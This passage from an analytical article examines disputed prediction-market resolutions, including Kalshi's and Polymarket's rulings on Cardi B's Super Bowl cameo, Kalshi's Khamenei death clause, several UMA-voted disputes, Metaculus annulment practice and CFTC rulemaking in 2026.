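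The commenter who wasn't worried replied that such surprises would help a trader about as often as they hurt her, so they would cancel out over thousands of markets. That would be true if the surprises were random. But two platforms may show different prices because some traders have noticed a difference in the wording, and a trader who looks for price gaps will then keep finding the pairs of questions most likely to settle differently.

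Pricing the risk of a void ruling also assumes that the risk stays constant. Traders can tolerate a void rate of 1% if nobody is trying to raise it. Augur's designers had aimed for 1%, but Krug put the actual rate at 10% during a period when the person who wrote a question could profit from a void ruling.

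## What happened when prediction markets voided a question, or refused to?

Whoever wrote the misleading questions on Augur planted the defects on purpose. Most of the best-known disputes since then have been over questions that people seem to have written in good faith, and platform staff or token holders had to decide whether the wording had failed. Two disputes from February 2026 are especially useful because competing platforms had asked nearly the same question about the same event.

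### Did Cardi B perform at the Super Bowl?

On 8 February 2026, the singer Bad Bunny headlined the Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly with several other celebrities. She danced and mouthed the lyrics but had no microphone. Kalshi and Polymarket had both let people bet on whether she would perform.

Kalshi's rules defined "performs" at length. Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) includes a trader's complaint that sets out the text. To perform, a person had to meet three conditions:

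1. She appears on stage or in the official broadcast.
2. She performs, for example by dancing, singing or working as a DJ.
3. She is a scheduled performer or makes a guest appearance during another artist's performance.

A list further down of things that do not constitute a performance included "Dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", even though an earlier clause gave dancing as an example of performing.

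More than half an hour after the show, traders were still betting millions of dollars on the answer, and the price was moving in both directions. Kalshi then paused trading and invoked its Rule 6.3(c), which, according to the law firm Steptoe, lets the exchange settle a contract at its sole discretion when the rules are ambiguous. Kalshi paid out each share at its last price before the pause, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

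Kalshi paid 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share, so traders who had bought for less made money and those who had paid more lost some. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, reports that the platform returned all the money to its users. Kalshi kept none of the money, but it did not refund what each trader had paid. Twenty No shares, for example, paid $14.80 whether the trader had bought them for $8 or $18.

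The trader whose complaint appears in Event Horizon thought the answer was plainly Yes. The trader argued that the second condition uses the verb "performs" and gives dancing as an example. The list of exclusions defines the noun "performance", which occurs only in the third condition and refers there to Bad Bunny's show. Nobody doubted that Bad Bunny had given a performance, and Cardi B had danced as a guest during it, so on this reading she met all three conditions.

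This reading is ingenious, but it makes the exclusion almost unnecessary, since nobody needs a rule about dancing without singing to decide whether the headline act performed. The opposite reading, that dancing without singing never counts, has a similar flaw because it makes the word "dancing" in the second condition redundant. Each reading makes some of the text pointless, which is a fairly good sign that the rules contradicted themselves.

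Kalshi voided the question because it doubted whether Cardi B had sung, not because of that contradiction. Kalshi told traders in a notice that celebrities who danced in the background but did not visibly sing or play an instrument had not performed. In a statement carried by AM 920 The Answer's *Cardi B's cameo in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show*, a Kalshi spokeswoman said that Cardi B was mouthing words but that "it was unclear if she was ‘singing’".

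That sentence could mean that Kalshi did not know whether any sound came out of Cardi B's mouth, in which case the evidence was missing and she could presumably have supplied it. It could also mean that Kalshi did not know whether silently mouthing a song counts as singing, which is a borderline case of a vague word. A rule that resolved doubtful cases to No would have settled the question either way. The word "visibly" in the notice adds to the confusion, because viewers could see her lips move, and by that standard she arguably did sing.

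Kalshi regarded the last price as "fair value", according to Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026). But everyone had seen the show by the time trading stopped, so the price reflected what traders expected Kalshi to decide, not the chance that Cardi B would perform. Kalshi then paid out based on their guess about its ruling instead of making a ruling itself. This compromise has some merit, because the side with the better argument should get more, and an equal split would have nearly doubled what Yes holders received. But if trading had stopped ten minutes earlier, the payout could have been different even though the facts were the same.

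Front Office Sports reports that a "markets team" of lawyers, former traders and market experts makes such decisions. A former employee wrote on X that he did not miss having to make "judge-like settlement decisions on the fly" as part of his job.

One Yes holder complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator that oversees Kalshi, and asked for $3,700, which equals the missing 74 cents a share on 5,000 Yes shares. The complaint alleged that the settlement violated the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs such exchanges. A CFTC spokesman declined to comment. Steptoe reports that the agency quickly distanced itself from the dispute, saying it does not write the exchanges' rulebooks. That position does little to help a trader whose complaint is about a rule that gives the exchange sole discretion.

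### The same appearance on Polymarket

Polymarket's rules were much shorter. The market would resolve Yes if Cardi B "performs live and in person" during the halftime show, and otherwise No. The primary source was footage of the show, supplemented by a consensus of credible reporting. The rules did not define "performs".

At some point Polymarket added a note of "additional context", under which taking part in the show without singing could qualify. Some traders complained that the note had appeared only after the show. If they were right, the note decided who won the bet instead of clarifying what traders were buying, because everyone already knew that she had danced and probably had not sung. Without the note, one ordinary reading of "performs" gives Yes and another gives No, and the original rules provide no way to choose between them.

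The market on whether Cardi B performed at the Super Bowl first resolved Yes, and traders disputed it. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) quotes one trader who thought nobody could count a cameo as a performance, and reports another's reply that performing does not mean only singing. Token holders were due to finish voting on 11 February, but AM 920 The Answer reported that night that there was no word on the final review. Steptoe later gave the result as Yes, citing the market's page as of 11 February.

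These two markets are the closest thing available to a controlled comparison of adjudicators, but their rules also differed. Kalshi had excluded dancing without singing, while Polymarket's note expressly allowed it, so one person could have ruled differently on the two without being inconsistent. The comparison does suggest that longer rules aren't necessarily clearer, since the longer set contradicted itself.

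The amount of money that depended on the question is unclear. Cohen puts the volume at more than $47.3 million on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket. Steptoe adds these and attributes about $57 million to Cardi B, but both totals include bets on other performers. Front Office Sports puts Polymarket's total at just under $10 million, with more than $5 million of it on Cardi B. Kalshi declined to give a separate figure for her.

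### A clause about death

Kalshi's next large dispute was over a question that did have an answer. In January 2026 it listed a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", about Iran's leader at the time. *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes an exception in the market's terms. If Khamenei left office solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before his death. If that price was missing, illogical or unfair, the Outcome Review Committee would decide the amounts.

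The clause exists because US law allows the CFTC to prohibit contracts that involve war, terrorism or assassination. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, maintains that a US-regulated exchange may not list a market that settles directly on someone's death. If Khamenei dies in office, he is no longer supreme leader, so the plain answer to the title is Yes, and the clause does not address any defect in the wording. It treats that one way of leaving office as a condition that calls off the bet, but the market settles at the last price instead of giving a refund. Other markets reserve that kind of payout for void questions.

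US and Israeli forces began striking Iran soon after midnight, New York time, on Saturday 28 February, and unconfirmed reports followed that they had killed Khamenei. Trading in Kalshi's market on his removal continued through the morning, and Kalshi displayed the market on its front page. It also posted on X that the odds had risen to 68%, with a reminder that his death would trigger a different settlement. Given the reports, a customer who had read only the market's title would have thought the contract was underpriced at 68 cents.

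### Which last price?

The dispute that followed was mainly about what "last" meant. According to O'Boyle, Kalshi changed its answer three times over the weekend of the strikes.

| Source | The last price is the one before... |
|---|---|
| The original terms | the death |
| First clarification | "confirmed reports" of the death |
| Second clarification | the death |
| Final settlement | the strikes began |

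The original terms work if a leader dies in hospital at a recorded time, but work badly if he dies in an air strike and nobody outside knows when. The first clarification replaced the death with something traders could observe, but the reports were still unconfirmed, so the last price had not yet been set and traders could still push it up. The market would then have paid Yes holders much more because Khamenei had probably been killed, which is what the clause was meant to prevent. A well-known trader called Domer wrote to Kalshi, "This feels like you turned a non-death market into an actual death market".

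Kalshi called its first clarification grammatically ambiguous and went back to using the death as the cutoff. It finally used the price from before the strikes, when a contract on Khamenei leaving office within the next 23 hours cost a little under 2 cents. A trader with 1,000 Yes shares in a contract that rose from 2 cents to 68 would receive $20 if the last price came from Friday night, and $680 if it came from Saturday morning. No theory of vagueness would help her, because the rules defined when a price counted as last, but nobody could apply them to the facts.

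The final choice may still have been within the terms, because they allowed the committee to replace an unfair price. But it was imperfect, since O'Boyle points out that even the price from before the strikes probably reflected the chance that Khamenei would be killed, as ships and aircraft were already moving. Press accounts of the settlement also differ. DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt* describes the price as the last one before official confirmation, while Chepkova (2026), in *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, describes it as the last one before the news broke. O'Boyle's account is more detailed and probably right, but customers had similar trouble working out what they were owed.

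### Who paid for the confusion

Kalshi refunded all trading fees and reimbursed everyone who had bought after the strikes began. According to Mansour, it also covered net losses so that no trader finished worse off, and the company lost $2.2 million. A trader who bought Yes at 60 cents on Saturday morning, for example, would have lost 58 cents when the share settled at about 2 cents, and the seller would have gained the same amount. Kalshi appears to have covered the buyer's loss without taking back the seller's profit. The exchange thus paid the kind of shortfall that prevented Augur from offering refunds.

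Some customers replied with screenshots of losses on trades they had made before the pause. A Kalshi employee answered that the money had arrived as separate credits, which were easy to miss. Domer thought Kalshi should have stopped trading sooner and reversed every trade made between the first strike and the pause. That would have cost the company less, but it would also have taken profits from traders who understood the rules and sold to people who didn't.

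Even with the reimbursements, traders who bought before the strikes expecting Khamenei to lose power earned little for being right. Those who had paid less than the settlement price made a small gain, and by Kalshi's account the others got their money back. O'Boyle gives the example of an investment fund that wants protection against upheaval in Iran. The fund most needs to insure against a leader's sudden death, which the clause excludes. But the clause also makes it less profitable to bet just before a leader's death, a benefit O'Boyle's argument leaves out. On Polymarket, where death counted as leaving office, DL News reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million after betting only hours before the strikes. Settlement at the earlier price would have given them almost nothing, although they could still have sold their shares at a profit while the market remained open.

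In *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, Breen puts the volume of Kalshi's contract at roughly $21.7 million, while Chepkova puts it at more than $50 million. Neither explains the difference, which could arise if one counted a single deadline and the other counted several.

On 2 March, Kalshi filed an amendment to Rule 6.3 with the CFTC. If the main subject of a contract dies before the contract expires, Kalshi may now settle at the last price "prior to the death". It may also halt trading when it reasonably believes the person has died, is about to die, or is in circumstances that may be causing a death. Kalshi said the amendment recorded its existing practice. The power to halt trading is an improvement, since most of the trouble came from trading that continued after the strikes. But the default cut-off is still the moment of death, which Kalshi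 had just found it could not use, so a similar case would again depend on the committee's discretion.

Chepkova reported on 4 March that the law firm Lieff Cabraser was investigating a possible class action, particularly whether Kalshi's disclosures and promotion had misled traders. By 9 March there was a $54 million lawsuit over bets related to the strikes, according to a Front Office Sports photo caption. Mansour responded that the clause had been in the published rules from the outset. That answers the charge that Kalshi changed the contract, but not the complaint about promotion, because a rule can be published and still be easy to miss.

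### One death, four contracts

Breen compares how other platforms had worded the same question.

| Platform | Condition for Yes | Treatment of death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Khamenei is out as Supreme Leader | Last-price settlement | No full payout to either side |
| Polymarket | He ceases to be Supreme Leader by 28 February | Counts as out | Yes, after a dispute |
| Gemini | He remains Supreme Leader through a given date, the earliest being 31 March | Ends his time in office | No |
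| PredictIt | He resigns, is removed, leaves or otherwise vacates office by 1 May | Counts as vacating | Yes |

Gemini's No and PredictIt's Yes agree, because the two markets asked opposite questions. The difference between Kalshi and Gemini is more surprising, since the CFTC regulates both but only Kalshi's contract had a death clause. An adjudicator who learned how to treat a leader's death from Gemini's market would therefore resolve Kalshi's incorrectly.

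Polymarket's dispute was about timing. Its rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and reports of Khamenei's death had appeared on the last day that counted. Some traders thought those reports were enough, while others argued they had not amounted to a consensus before the deadline. Both sides could accept that he died on 28 February and still disagree about whether the death or the consensus had to come by then. If only the death had to meet the deadline, the adjudicator could wait for better reports. Chepkova, writing four days after the strikes, reports that the market resolved Yes. DL News puts its volume at more than $529 million.

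### Zelensky's suit and Venezuela's election

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes two earlier Polymarket disputes in which UMA's voters picked a side even though many traders thought the terms had failed.

In 2025, people bet more than $200 million in a prediction market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit. He came to a NATO summit in a jacket and trousers that the BBC, the New York Post and others described as a suit. The market first resolved Yes, but UMA's token holders disputed this and the result changed to No. Each No share paid a dollar, twice what it would have paid under a 50-50 ruling.

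Zelensky's outfit may be a borderline case, because people can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give each feature of a suit, such as the cut of the jacket and whether the trousers match. There is still a respectable argument for No: if Yes requires a clear suit, an arguable one is not enough. But voters would have to find that requirement in the rules, and press descriptions of the outfit gave Yes holders good reason to think it met any ordinary standard.

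a16z crypto treats the case mainly as a conflict of interest, because large holders of UMA's token can vote on markets in which they have bet. That objection would apply to a 50-50 ruling as well. A voter who owned Yes shares would have preferred it to No, so voiding the question would not have removed the suspicion. It would only have changed whom people suspected.

After Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders had put more than $6 million into the Polymarket contract, and they disagreed over whether it should follow "official information", which favoured Maduro, or a "consensus of credible reporting", which favoured the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González. UMA's voters settled it for González. Some traders complained that the voters had ignored the rules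 and that their money had been stolen.

A candidate can "win" by getting the most votes or by being declared the winner, and in most elections the difference does not matter. Here, a trader who bought Maduro shares because she expected the government to declare him the winner regardless of the count was right, and one who bought González shares because he expected Venezuelans to vote for him may have been right too. The two readings give different answers, so the all-readings test does not settle the question, and the correct ruling depends on whether the rules ranked one source above the other. If they did, the voters resolving the market should have followed that ranking even if they despised the official result. If they did not, 50-50 was the more defensible ruling, although it would have paid half a dollar a share to people who had relied on an announcement that many observers thought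 fraudulent.

A reader commented on a16z crypto's article that AI judges help when information exists but is ambiguous, but not when there is no authoritative source. There were plenty of sources on Venezuela, but the contract had no accepted order of priority among them.

### When the named source is late or wrong

Naming a single source avoids the Venezuelan problem but can produce an answer that few people like. a16z crypto describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end. The market's rules relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal agency for government staff. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the website did not show the change until the 13th, so traders who had bet on the 12th lost.

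They had reason to complain, but that didn't justify voiding the question. Under the rules, the question was effectively when the website would report the end of the shutdown, and it had a clear answer. An adjudicator who voided it because the result seemed unfair would have taken money from traders who had read the rules and allowed for a delay in updating the web page. The question's author could have avoided the problem by making the outcome depend on the signature and using the website only as evidence.

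A corrupted source is a harder case than a late one. Another market, on territorial control in Ukraine, relied on a particular online map, and someone allegedly edited the map to change the outcome. Following the rules literally would reward the person who made the edit. An adjudicator has a better reason to disregard the altered map than the late shutdown website, whose operators were not trying to win a bet. The adjudicator should first try to use the unaltered map, if one exists, because voiding the question with a split payout would still pay the manipulator something.

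### Annulment where no money is at stake

Metaculus questions have the same defects, but the site has no money to divide when it annuls one. Its forecasters earn scores, and an annulled question produces none, so nobody has to choose between paying 26 cents and 50 or decide which price was the last reliable one. This may be part of why the site can annul about 8% of its questions, a rate that would be alarming on an exchange.

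Metaculus's written policy also separates unclear wording from unclear facts, which Kalshi's notice on Cardi B did not do. Under the Metaculus labels, that question would be "Annulled" if the problem was a contradiction between two clauses about dancing, and "Ambiguous" if the wording was clear enough but it was uncertain whether she made any sound. The question on Venezuela's election would probably be "Annulled" if the problem was the meaning of "win", and "Ambiguous" if it was who got more votes. Neither label fits the question on Khamenei's removal, because the event and the rule were both clear and only the price was in doubt.

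The labels don't affect a forecaster's score, but whoever writes the next question can use them to see what to fix. An exchange could publish the same labels alongside its payout with almost no extra work.

### What the US regulator has asked

The CFTC (2026) raised disputed resolutions in a consultation published on 16 March, about five weeks after the Super Bowl. By law, an exchange must enforce the terms of the contracts it lists. The agency asked what it should consider about an exchange's resolution criteria, and what rules it should expect an exchange to have for disputes over whether an event occurred. It also asked how an existing duty to provide for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, applies. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reads the question as a sign that the agency was aware of recent disputes. The question did not cover what a contract should pay when its terms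 fail.

The consultation suggested credit default swaps as a possible model. These contracts pay out if a company or country fails to pay its debts, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default or similar event has happened. Disputes therefore go to a standing body with a procedure. But a16z crypto notes that critics accuse these committees of opacity, inconsistent results and conflicts of interest. Traders make much the same complaints about UMA. Adopting the model would therefore establish who decides, but not whether they should have a stake in the answer.

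No rule devoted to disputed resolutions had followed by early December 2026. The CFTC did propose a rule in June, but it concerns which event contracts are contrary to the public interest. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, 2026) includes one related factor in its outline, the exchange's capacity to administer a contract. That factor applies to contracts that involve activities listed in the statute, such as war, assassination and gaming, so it is more relevant to a market on Khamenei than to one on a halftime show. KPMG (2026) noted in August that later rules might address the general duties of exchanges, and the question about disputes belongs under those duties.

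The CFTC issued two final rules in the autumn. The first, approved in November, changes how exchanges report data (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The second completes the June proposal on the public interest (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 4 December 2026).

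For now, an exchange's own rulebook decides most of these cases. Steptoe advises exchanges to define key terms, rank their sources, test contracts against unusual outcomes and limit their own discretion, all of which would prevent disputes. It also advises them to require individual arbitration and have customers waive class actions. Those terms would mostly keep disputes out of court, which would weaken one of the safeguards that make a void ruling easier to accept than a judge's refusal to decide.

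### The disputes that nobody reports

In all the main cases, the adjudicator had an alternative to a plain Yes or No. Kalshi used its alternative twice, while UMA's voters declined theirs for both Zelensky and Venezuela. Traders were angry each time, so their anger doesn't show which rulings were right. The dispute was usually over a point that the question's author could have settled in a sentence, such as whether dancing counts or which source prevails. The Khamenei market did have such a sentence, but the dispute shifted to its wording.

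These cases can't show how often adjudicators void questions, or how often they are right to. Journalists wrote about them because they involved famous people, large sums and furious losers. Journalists don't cover a small market on a cancelled chess match that a platform voids without complaint, so void rulings look more contentious than they are. They also don't hear about a defective question that voters confidently resolve as Yes if the losers don't notice the defect, which hides some of the failures to void.

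A researcher could do better with UMA, because its rulings are on a public blockchain and Nechepurenko has already reconstructed many of the oracle's records. The researcher could list every p3 ruling, add a random sample of Yes and No rulings, and ask independent readers to judge each question from its rules and the facts without seeing the result. To do the same for Kalshi, researchers would first need the exchange to publish a complete list of the times it has used Rule 6.3(c).
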